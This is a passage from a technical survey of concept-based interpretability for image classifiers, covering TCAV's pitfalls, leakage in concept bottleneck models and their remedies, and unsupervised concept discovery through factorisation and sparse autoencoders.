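A CAV is computed for one layer, but the doctor asked about the whole network. To study this difference, Nicolson and colleagues made Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four objects of varying shape, colour and texture. The classes are combinations such as "solid red squares", so a network must use these concepts to classify the images accurately.

Linear classifiers detected shapes with at least 93% accuracy in the layers tested. Yet the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" when tested at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Results also varied between layers in a network trained on ordinary photographs. Stripes raised the scores for tiger and leopard at a late layer, but tests at earlier layers suggested that neither class was sensitive to stripes. The classifiers for stripes were over 96% accurate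 at all of these layers.

There is a mathematical reason not to expect agreement. Let f be the part of the network between two layers. A CAV v₁ in the earlier layer and a CAV v₂ in the later one have the same effect if

**f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂**

for every activation a. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires f to be a linear function plus one that repeats itself with every step of v₁. Ordinary networks are not built that way. Many of them replace negative numbers by zero between layers. If a step along v₁ adds 1 to an entry, an entry of 2 becomes 3 and the next layer receives the whole increase. An entry of −5 becomes −4, and the next layer receives zero before and after. No single v₂ can match both cases.

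Such a mismatch doesn't always reverse the result. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often it does with an agreement score that is 1 when all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline and 0 when they split evenly. The score averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on 96 concept-class pairs in the photograph network. Even splits were rare, occurring in 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% in the photograph network. But in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side of the baseline from the majority.

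Researchers who tested a skin-cancer network for its response to rulers in the picture found that one layer indicated a positive influence and another a negative one, although the accuracy of the classifiers differed by less than one percentage point. They recommend testing several layers, which exposes such a disagreement but doesn't settle it. Both results could be correct, because each layer may represent a different part of the concept. Images generated to match the concept activation vector for "car" showed boxy shapes at early layers and recognisable sections of cars at later ones. Researchers should at least choose the layers before they see the scores, or they can pick whichever layer supports their hypothesis.

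### Concepts that occur together

Microaneurysms and haemorrhages often appear in the same eye, so a CAV trained on photographs with microaneurysms may point partly towards haemorrhages, and its score will then reflect both. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, and produced it on purpose in a version of Elements where only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", "red" had high scores across several layers, as did "stripes" and "triangle". In a version where objects could have any combination of colour and shape, only "stripes" and "triangle" did.

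They consider the score for "red" misleading because the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, whatever the colours. This shows that the network didn't need red, but not that red had no influence. Only triangles were red, so a network could have used red as an extra cue for striped triangles without making mistakes. TCAV cannot show whether this network did.

The practical check for entanglement is to compare the CAVs of related concepts by cosine similarity. In a third version of Elements, where red and triangle always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. The comparison also revealed the opposite kind of entanglement, in which the CAV for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green" and so represented "red, not blue and not green".

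Doubtful scores can look plausible, as they did when Nicolson and colleagues tested a skin-cancer network for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. The linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate with random images as the second set, when guessing would give 50%, and 60–75% accurate with images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. Yet the CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the CAV for irregular ones, although the two features are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this happened because both CAVs used the same images without vessels as their second set, and they conclude that none of the scores for medical features can be interpreted.

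The likeness may arise because the second set contains no visible vessels, so the easiest way to separate it from irregular vessels is to detect vessels of any kind. The CAV would then represent vessels in general, whatever its label. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs, which replace the random images in the second set with examples of a competing concept. Irregular vessels would then be compared directly with regular ones, and whatever they have in common would cancel out. The resulting score shows only which of the two concepts is more closely associated with the class, not whether either matters much. If two concepts always occur together, no choice of examples can separate them.

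### Dependence on position

In many image networks, the activation is a coarse map of the picture with a group of numbers for each position, so a CAV also has weights for each position. If most of the concept photographs show microaneurysms on the left, the CAV may represent "microaneurysm on the left".

To check whether a concept activation vector (CAV) depends on where the concept appears in an image, Nicolson and colleagues map the length of the CAV's weight vector at each position. CAVs trained on images with stripes on the left had most of their weight on the left. The map should average CAVs trained with different random sets of images, because each set adds its own uneven pattern. Averaging over 30 repeats largely cancelled out these patterns.

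A researcher may also want to test whether a network's response to a concept depends on the concept's position. In a network that recognised "striped triangles on the left", the response to stripes did depend on where they were. The CAV for stripes on the left had a high score, while the one for stripes on the right often did no better than random CAVs.

When position should not matter, varying it in the example images can help, but it may not fully remove a CAV's dependence on it. In the skin-cancer study, the CAV for dark image borders put most of its weight at the top. Randomly flipping the example images made its classifier more accurate but improved the map only slightly, apparently because the network represented dark borders unevenly. These maps are unavailable for transformers, a common network design, because their activations don't keep the same kind of grid. Early results suggest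 that CAVs depend on position in transformers too.

### Directions bent by noise

Even with well-matched examples, the linear classifier may not give the doctor the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Its weights are chosen to best separate the two sets, and they can point in a different direction.

Suppose a microaneurysm raises the first of a layer's two numbers by 1 but not the second, while a brighter photograph raises both equally. The true direction of the concept is (1, 0). The classifier does best by subtracting the second number from the first, which cancels out brightness, so its CAV points along (1, −1), 45 degrees from the true direction. Now suppose the grade 2 score depends only on the second number, with gradient (0, 1). Microaneurysms then have no effect on this score. But the gradient's dot product with the CAV is negative for every photograph, so the TCAV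 score is 0, as it would be if microaneurysms always lowered the grade 2 score.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based CAV that drops the classifier. In general it is the covariance between the activations and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. When the label is simply yes or no, this amounts to

**v ∝ (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it).**

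In the example, brightness averages out if both sets are equally bright, and the result is (1, 0).

To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions. They then measured the true direction by comparing each image's activation with and without the concept. On three datasets, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction at all 13 layers they tested in one network. The ordinary CAVs were better at detecting whether the concept was present, so a method that has to detect concepts, such as a bottleneck model, may work better with them.

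They also ran TCAV on artificial birds whose species depended on a single body part, so an accurate network had to use that part. In two of three networks, only the pattern-based CAVs gave the most extreme scores possible. In the third, all methods did. The comparison measured how far each score was from 0.5 in either direction, so a score of 0 (the part always counts against the species) would have rated as well as a score of 1.

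A more direct test of the directions is to try to remove the timestamp's influence. Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV, then used a heatmap method to measure how much of the output depended on the timestamp. In one network, the timestamp's share fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based CAV, but only to between 54% and 60% with ordinary CAVs. In the other two networks, the pattern-based CAV reduced the share only slightly, from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%.

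The remedy works only if the unwanted variation is unrelated to the concept. If the photographs with microaneurysms were also brighter and brightness added 1 to both averages, the difference of the averages would be (2, 1). The TCAV score in the example would then be 1 instead of 0, which is equally wrong. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

### Tampering with the examples

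Because a few dozen images define a concept, small changes to them can alter every later result. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, altered each pixel of the concept images by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, choosing changes that moved the images' activations towards the average activation of unrelated images. In another version, they moved the activations of corgi pictures towards those of a honeycomb texture, and the network then appeared to rely on corgis to recognise honeycombs.

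The score here is the average size of the sensitivities instead of the share of positive ones. For stripes and zebras, altering the concept images to attack one layer lowered that layer's score from 0.90 to 0.39. The attacker doesn't need access to the network under test, because images altered using one network also lowered the scores in nearly all the tested layers of two networks with different designs. Repeating the test with new random sets doesn't protect against the attack, since every repeat includes the altered concept images.

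Plain random noise also changed the average at the same layer, from 0.90 to 0.62, although at three other layers the change was 0.08 or less. For most users this matters more than sabotage, because photographs from another camera or with stronger compression also differ in small ways. Brown and Kvinge call for better security around the examples and more robust methods, but offer no defence. Users can keep the original images secure and repeat the test with a little noise added. The repeat test would reveal a fragile result, but not necessarily a deliberate attack.

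### Concepts without a single direction

All these versions of the CAV assume that one straight direction can represent the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) explain in *Concept Activation Regions* why this assumption can fail even in an accurate network. For example, a network that sorts pictures into tigers, zebras, lions and cows might place their activations near the four corners of a square: tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). Straight lines can separate any two of the animals, which is enough to classify them, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. A pattern-based CAV doesn't help, because the striped and plain animals have roughly the same average activation, (0, 0).

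Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region, which may consist of several separate patches. They start from a kernel κ, a function that is larger the closer two activations are. For N examples with the concept (a⁺) and N without it (a⁻), the concept density at an activation a is

**ρ(a) = (1/N) Σ κ(a, a⁺ₙ) − (1/N) Σ κ(a, a⁻ₙ).**

It is positive where examples of the concept are more densely packed. In practice, they train a classifier with a curved boundary on the same kernel, which is faster with many examples, and call the part of the space that it assigns to the concept the concept activation region. The score for a class, TCAR, is

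**TCAR = (class-k inputs whose activation lies in the region) / (all class-k inputs).**

In the example, "stripes" would score close to 1 for tigers and zebras and close to 0 for lions and cows.

TCAR solves the geometric problem, but it shows only that the concept can be read from the activations, not that the network uses it. Its formula contains no gradient or class score, and measures how often the activations of a class resemble those of the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that TCAR agrees better than TCAV with human labels of which concepts occur in which class. This supports TCAR as a measure of what the activations contain, but human labels of the images cannot show whether the network uses those concepts. A curved boundary can also overfit a few dozen examples more easily than a straight one, so it is more important to check its accuracy on new examples.

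### What to report with a TCAV score

Nicolson and colleagues reviewed studies that had used CAVs on medical images and on common image datasets. Almost none had checked for disagreement between layers, entanglement or position dependence, and the few exceptions had only tested more than one layer. A reader can judge a TCAV score much better if it comes with the following:

- The concept images and the images without the concept, or at least their number, source and selection rule, since other examples can change the explanation.
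- The classifier's accuracy on images it was not trained on, for each layer. Nicolson and colleagues generally required 90%, though the skin-cancer study fell short of that for its medical features.
- The scores at every layer tested, including those that were not significant, and the reason for choosing these layers.
- The number of repeats, the spread of the scores, the scores of random CAVs, and a p-value corrected for the number of concepts, classes and layers tested.
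- The average size of the sensitivities, and the share of images whose sign changes between repeats.
- The similarity between the CAVs of concepts that tend to occur together or exclude each other.
- A map of the CAV's weights by position, where the network's design allows it.
- The score from a pattern-based CAV, and the score after adding slight noise to the concept images. If either differs much from the original, the result depends on how the direction was fitted.

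## Building a network that predicts through concepts

TCAV examines a network not designed around concepts, so the network may not represent a concept as a clean direction. A doctor who finds a mistake also can't correct it. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is meant to solve both problems by predicting concepts and computing its output from those predictions alone.

### Two predictors in a row

The concept predictor g turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of predicted concept values ĉ. The output predictor f turns that list into a prediction ŷ:

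**ŷ = f(g(x))**

Usually g is a large network and f is a simple function, often a weighted sum, so that a reader can see how much each concept contributes to the output. Every training example needs an input x, the correct concept values c and the correct output y.

Researchers had built such models for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with a simple recipe: resize one layer of a standard network so that it has one number per concept, and train that layer to match the concept labels. They compared three ways of training the two parts:

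- **Independent.** Fit g to the concept labels, and separately fit f to the true concept values. The output predictor receives predicted values only once the model is in use.
- **Sequential.** Fit g first, then fit f to the values that g predicts.
- **Joint.** Fit both at once, by minimising the following loss over the training examples:

**L = L_output(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)**

The number λ sets how much concept errors count relative to output errors. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

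Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. The knee models predicted the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird models predicted which of 200 species a photograph showed, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | Knees: root mean square error of the grade | Birds: wrong species |
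|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the knee task, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. But the bottleneck models got only about 3% of the bird concept labels wrong, against 9.3% for linear classifiers trained afterwards on the ordinary network's activations.

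The main attraction was that an expert could intervene by correcting the concepts a model predicted. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts with their true values, the error on the knee task fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models did best when all ten were replaced, because their output predictor had learned from true values. These results are optimistic because the experiments assumed an expert who never makes mistakes. The bird results are also optimistic because Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote.

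An intervention changes a value inside the model but does not change the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate, even if reducing the swelling itself would not affect the arthritis.

Interventions didn't always improve accuracy. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 became slightly less accurate when given the true concepts. Corrections didn't help the joint bird model either until Koh and colleagues connected f to probabilities instead of unbounded scores, which raised its error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%. They attributed the bird result partly to having to set the unbounded scores arbitrarily. The knee result is harder to dismiss, because it means the true concepts were less useful to the output predictor than the predicted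 ones.

### How a correct concept can carry the wrong information

The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input has nothing more to add about the output. In symbols,

**I(Y; X | C) = 0**

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the input X reduces uncertainty about the output Y, given that the concepts C are already known. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that bottleneck models make this assumption implicitly. For the retina, it means that if two photographs show the same lesions, nothing else in them can help to predict the grade. If that is false, an output predictor that receives only the true concepts has to guess. One that receives predicted values may not have to, because those values can carry the missing information. This is leakage.

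Suppose two bird species, A and B, both have a wing bar (a pale stripe across the wing), and "wing bar" is the only concept. The correct concept value is 1 for every photograph, so that value cannot distinguish the species. But the concept predictor outputs 0.90 for photographs of A and 0.94 for photographs of B. The output predictor learns to separate the species at a threshold of 0.92 and is always right. Someone who checked the concept predictions would find them correct for every photograph, with high confidence.

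An expert looks at a photograph of A, sees the wing bar, and corrects the value from 0.90 to 1.0. The new value is above 0.92, so the model changes its answer to B, which is wrong even though the correction was accurate. If the expert corrected every photograph, the model would always answer B. With equal numbers of photographs of each species, its accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%.

Joint training encourages this code. The usual concept loss for a concept that is present is −ln(ĉ), which is 0.105 at 0.90 and 0.062 at 0.94. Using both values instead of 0.94 throughout therefore raises the average concept loss by 0.022. Guessing between two species gives an output loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a confident output predictor can remove nearly all of it by using the code. The code therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 30. Koh and colleagues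 used 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the predicted values ĉ add about the output when the yes-or-no concepts c are already known:

**leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)**

Here H is the remaining uncertainty. In the example it is 1 bit given only the true concept and 0 given the predicted value as well, so one bit leaks. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes this task leakage from leakage between concepts, in which the predicted value of one concept contains more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does. In real models, researchers can only estimate these quantities. A rougher check is to train a second output predictor on the true concepts. If the bottleneck model is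 more accurate than this predictor, it must be getting information from somewhere other than the concepts.

### Evidence from trained models

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) ran that check on the knee X-rays with one concept at a time. A predictor given the true value of a single concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models limited to the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten, so the bottleneck had let through almost all the predictive information beyond that concept.

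Sequential training should be safer, since g learns without reference to the output. But Margeloiu and colleagues' sequential models also beat the true concept in nine cases out of ten, though by less than 0.1, and Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed clear leakage under sequential training. Their model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always absent. A bottleneck without leakage would have scored 50%, but theirs scored 69%. A predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and that distance carries unintended information about the digit.

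Missing concepts make this worse. In another of their experiments, the output was 1 if at least two of three independent properties were present, but the concept list contained only two of the properties. A predictor given the true values of those two properties scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The joint bottleneck model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept values also contained information about the third property, and could be used to predict it with a score of about 0.75. The learned weights also made one of the concepts seem more important to the output than it was.

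A complete list of concepts doesn't prevent leakage. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) used the bird photographs and a set of hospital records whose concepts fully determined the output, an early-warning score for deteriorating patients. Sequential and joint models quickly became less accurate as true concept values replaced predicted ones, and they still made mistakes when given every true value. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped sequential bird models, so the damage probably depends on details of the training and on how the corrected values are set.

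The bird results also show that a concept score can easily hide the problem. The last column below gives the share of photographs in which all concepts were right.

| Bird model | Species right | All concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted one after another | 81.7% | 81.4% |

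With λ = 0.01, the model got at least one concept wrong in almost every photograph but still named the species as accurately as the other models did. Koh and colleagues, using the same λ, reported that only 3.1% of concept labels were wrong, slightly fewer than in their independent model. With 112 concepts, that is an average of three or four errors per photograph, but the average doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in a few difficult photographs or spread over all of them.

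### Right concept, wrong part of the image

A concept predictor can be accurate and still predict "leg colour" from something other than the legs. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps for individual bird concepts, using photographs in which the models had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the heatmap covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of their three heatmap methods highlighted the leg. Both joint and independent models had this problem, so fitting g to the concept labels alone did not prevent it.

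Heatmaps are weak evidence, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heatmap methods are poorly suited to bottleneck models. But the experiments with covered image parts support the same conclusion without heatmaps, since the models kept producing values for concepts that were no longer visible.

The labels may be part of the problem. If every crow in the training set is labelled "black wings", a concept predictor can recognise the crow and infer the label from the species. Its prediction is scored as correct even when the wings aren't visible. The explanation "crow, because black wings" then reverses the actual inference. A model that grades retinal images could similarly infer haemorrhages from the other lesions that usually accompany them, and a doctor who treated the predicted haemorrhages as separate evidence for the grade would be counting those lesions twice.

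Labelling concepts for each image instead of each class removes the most obvious incentive for a network to infer concepts from the class. Knab and colleagues describe models that tie each concept to particular pixels, patches or objects, which makes it easier to check where a concept came from. Such a model can still look in the correct region but respond to something other than the concept.

### Concepts that solve the task with the wrong meaning

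In a reasoning shortcut, a concept value may be a clean yes or no about something other than the intended concept. This differs from leakage, in which the value contains more information than it should. According to Knab and colleagues, researchers have studied reasoning shortcuts mainly in models whose output predictor is a logical rule or a program. Such models often don't need exhaustive concept labels, because the rule limits which combinations of concepts fit each output.

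Suppose the rule is to refer a patient if the photograph shows microaneurysms or haemorrhages, and the training data record only who should be referred. A concept predictor could swap the names of the two concepts and still get every referral right. For a photograph with haemorrhages only, the model would display "microaneurysm: 1, haemorrhage: 0". A doctor who corrected only the first value, changing it to 0, would cancel a referral that the patient needed.

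A few expert labels for each concept would expose a complete swap like this one. Rounding the values wouldn't help, since they are already zeros and ones, and a more transparent rule wouldn't help either, because the rule is correct. A partial shortcut is harder to find. For instance, "haemorrhage" might also respond to a kind of camera glare that is common in referred patients. The labelled sample would then have to include images with glare but no haemorrhage.

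### What a large number of concepts can hide

Researchers often compare bottleneck models by accuracy, which favors models with more concepts regardless of what the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with random concepts. Using images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, they defined each concept by whether a randomly weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random threshold. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

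| Random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A hundred meaningless concepts came within seven points of the 99% accuracy reached by a network that used the pixels directly. Predictions made from only the concepts' yes-or-no values were still right far more often than guesses would be. This isn't surprising, because eight yes-or-no values have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. High accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore poor evidence that any of them means what its name suggests.

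The form of the concept values also affects accuracy. In an artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues used the same concepts throughout and got 74.5% accuracy from the true values, 95.9% from predicted values without limits, and 89.5% from predicted values squeezed between 0 and 1. Judging the concepts' relevance by accuracy would therefore lead to a different conclusion for each design.

One way to make comparisons fairer is to hold the number of effective concepts (NEC) constant. For an output predictor that is a weighted sum,

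**NEC = (number of non-zero weights) / (number of classes).**

If a bird model has 1,000 concepts but gives each of its 200 species only five non-zero weights, its NEC is 5. Before two models' accuracies are compared, training can push weights to zero until both have the same NEC, so that neither scores higher just because it uses more concepts for each class. Having fewer non-zero weights also keeps the explanations short.

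A low NEC doesn't prevent leakage. In the wing-bar example, each species needs only one weight, and the single concept value still encodes the whole answer. Different species may also use different concepts, so a model with an NEC of 5 can still use hundreds of concepts overall. Reporting a control with random concepts at the same NEC would help, because the named concepts should at least outperform it.

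### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to use hard concepts, which pass only yes or no to the output predictor f. In the wing-bar example, 0.90 and 0.94 both become 1, so the code disappears. Havasi and colleagues train f on true concept values, so it has no chance to learn a code. They then draw many yes-or-no combinations from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting predictions.

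On the birds, this lowered accuracy by about three points compared with the best joint model. Most of the loss came from drawing each concept separately, which can produce impossible combinations such as an animal with both fur and scales. When Havasi and colleagues predicted the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account each time, the gap shrank to one point. By their timings, this took about five times as much computation for the birds and seven times as much for the hospital records.

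Rounding also discards the difference between a clear haemorrhage and a doubtful one. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) keeps some of this information by running the concept predictor several times with random parts switched off, rounding the concepts in each run, and averaging the results. On artificial data whose concepts were useless for the task, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. Averaging the unrounded values let information leak again. But rounded concepts still can't supply information that the list lacks, and the random-concept results show that a long enough list can carry unintended information even when every concept is a yes or no.

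An information penalty, added to the training loss, can discourage concept values from carrying information beyond the concept itself. It would push 0.90 and 0.94 toward the same value, and the model would lose its ability to tell A from B. This should reduce accuracy only a little if the list of concepts is complete, but may reduce it a lot if the list is incomplete. The penalty also depends on mutual information, which is hard to estimate accurately.

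A substitute that needs less computation is to make the concept values uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, a number whose distribution is symmetric around zero is uncorrelated with its own square. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model on digits and could still predict every concept from every part of the representation. They recommend minimising the mutual information between concepts, provided the concepts are independent. Microaneurysms and haemorrhages are not independent, so for the retina this penalty would remove medical information along with the leak.

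**Side channels.** Another approach adds unnamed values to hold information that the list of concepts leaves out. Koh and colleagues had worried that such a channel would also carry the named concepts, so that the model could ignore a correction to them. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three properties, an extra value did not reliably capture the missing property and sometimes contained parts of the other two.

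Havasi and colleagues had better results. With only some of the bird or hospital concepts available, their side channel made a hard model as accurate as a joint one, and corrections remained effective. The reason may be that their output predictor received the true concepts during training, so it did not need to get them from the side channel. Comparing the model's output with and without the side channel shows how much of it depends on unnamed information. Their completeness score, which is 0 for the wing bar, expresses this as the information that the concepts give about the output divided by the information that the concepts and the input give together.

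**Concept embeddings** represent each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single number. The model computes two versions of the list from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention swaps one for the other. Since both versions contain information from the image, a correction no longer erases the leaked information, and these models can combine good accuracy with useful corrections. However, the user still sees only a single score for the concept, while f receives the whole list. The extra information is also spread over all the concepts, so users can't switch it off as they could a side channel.

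**Probabilistic concepts.** Sinha and Zhang list models that predict a distribution for each concept among the remedies for leakage, but their comparison does not credit ProbCBM, one of the main examples, with preventing it. Leakage is still possible because two species can have different distributions for "wing bar", just as they can have different single values. These models represent uncertainty better but require more computation, and Knab and colleagues note that nobody has systematically compared how well calibrated the uncertainties are.

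Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped to develop concept embeddings, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists in practice are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage must be inaccurate. He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack, and if each concept's own contribution stays in the part of the model that an intervention changes. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss:

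**L_int = L_output(f(g(x | C := c)), y)**

The new term is the output loss after all concepts have been set to their true values, so the model also learns to predict from corrected concepts. He tested it on the birds with only 22 concepts and 500 unnamed extra values. The model named the species correctly 73.3% of the time, against 47.6% for an independent model with the same concepts, and detected the concepts almost as well as that model. Corrections now improved the predictions, though they had been nearly useless without the new term. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent models trained from different random starts.

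This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful. The model gained 26 points from values without names, and comparing the five largest weights shows little about the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies, correctly, that a model without leakage can't fully explain the task either when concepts are missing. But that model's explanation does cover everything that reaches its output predictor. He also sets aside the safety objection that the extra information may include shortcuts, such as camera glare, because every neural network has that problem. That doesn't answer the objection for a user who chose a bottleneck model to rule out such shortcuts.

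The choice depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who has to give the complete reasons for a decision needs hard concepts and must either accept lower accuracy or add more concepts. Someone who mainly wants an accurate model that responds sensibly to corrections can use a side channel or embeddings, as long as nobody presents the concepts as the whole explanation.

### Robustness and the missing tests

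Koh and colleagues tested whether a model forced to identify birds through concepts, such as those describing wings and beaks, is less easily misled by backgrounds. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share each concept, so "black wings" had appeared in front of many backgrounds during training and was less tied to any one of them. The bottleneck model was still wrong about half the time, so it was far from immune to backgrounds, and Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

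Attackers can also target the concepts. Sinha and Zhang describe small changes to an image that remove a concept from the model's list, add one, or do both, without changing the final prediction. A doctor would then see a correct grade with a false explanation, and monitoring the grade would not reveal that the explanation was false. In another attack, a planted combination of concept values triggers a prediction the attacker has chosen. Defences exist against some of these attacks, and separate methods deal with noisy concept labels and with data that change after training. Knab and colleagues found no framework that covers disturbed inputs, bad labels and changing data together.

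Their review of more than 100 papers also found no standard way to measure leakage or to test whether concepts are grounded in the right part of the input. Some researchers estimate mutual information, others correct concepts and measure the change in accuracy, and others compare each input with typical examples. These tests can disagree about the same model. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model does well when its concepts are corrected, but would do badly on any test that measures information from outside those concepts. Researchers who report only one of these tests may have picked, even unintentionally, the one their model passes.

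## Discovering concepts without labels

TCAV and bottleneck models are limited to concepts that someone has thought to list. Discovery methods instead search a network's activations for recurring patterns, which people or language models then name.

### Grouping pieces of images

ACE (automatic concept-based explanations), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), finds concepts for one class at a time:

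1. Cut images of the class into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. Small segments tend to capture colours and textures, and large ones capture objects.
2. Resize each segment, feed it to the network and record its activation at one layer.
3. Sort the activations into groups of similar ones.
4. Treat each group as the examples of one concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

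*ConceptExplainer* (2022) takes 50 images of a class by default, segments each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, and sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into ten groups. The centre of each group can serve as the concept's CAV, according to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022).

*A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) notes that someone still has to look through the groups and match them to concepts. Because ACE groups image segments, it can't find concepts that aren't patches of pixels, such as the scale of a photograph. It also puts each segment in exactly one group, even if the segment shows both a microaneurysm and a haemorrhage.

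### Writing activations as sums of parts

Matrix factorisation lets one piece of an image contain several concepts in different amounts. ICE (invertible concept-based explanations) and CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization) both work this way. In *CRAFT* (2022), the pieces are random crops of images. Their activations form a matrix A with one row per crop, and the method looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, that minimise

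**½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W.**

Each column of W is the direction of one concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Suppose a layer produces three numbers and the method has found the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A crop with the activation (3, 1, 4) contains three units of the first concept and one of the second, because 3 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (3, 1, 4). Clustering would have to assign this crop to a single group.

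Without negative numbers, concepts can add up but never cancel out, which makes the sums easier to interpret. The method therefore suits only layers whose activations are never negative. To explain a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amount of each concept that best rebuilds the image's activation. If a concept seems to combine several things, the user can take images that contain it and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer.

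The user decides how many concepts to look for, usually far fewer than the number of entries in an activation. If a network represented more concepts than a layer's activation has entries, this search would miss most of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do exactly that. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

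**x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ**

where x is an activation, each f is the direction of one feature, and m is much larger than the number of entries in x. The amounts a are never negative, and most of them are zero for any one input.

This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. In a layer with 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. Features therefore barely interfere with each other as long as few are active at once. The hypothesis would also explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

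A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns the activation into a list of amounts z, and its decoder turns the amounts back into an approximate activation x̂:

**z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)**

**x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec**

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary of directions. The function σ sets negative amounts to zero. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

**L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ**

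averaged over many activations. As in the DictXAI formula, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty, which favours few active entries. Some newer designs limit the number of active entries directly. TopK keeps the k largest amounts for each input, and BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, so that some inputs can have more active entries than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry.

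For example, a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 and a four-entry dictionary might receive the activation (2, 0.9, 1.3). For simplicity, its encoder measures how far the activation lies along each direction, and the b terms are zero.

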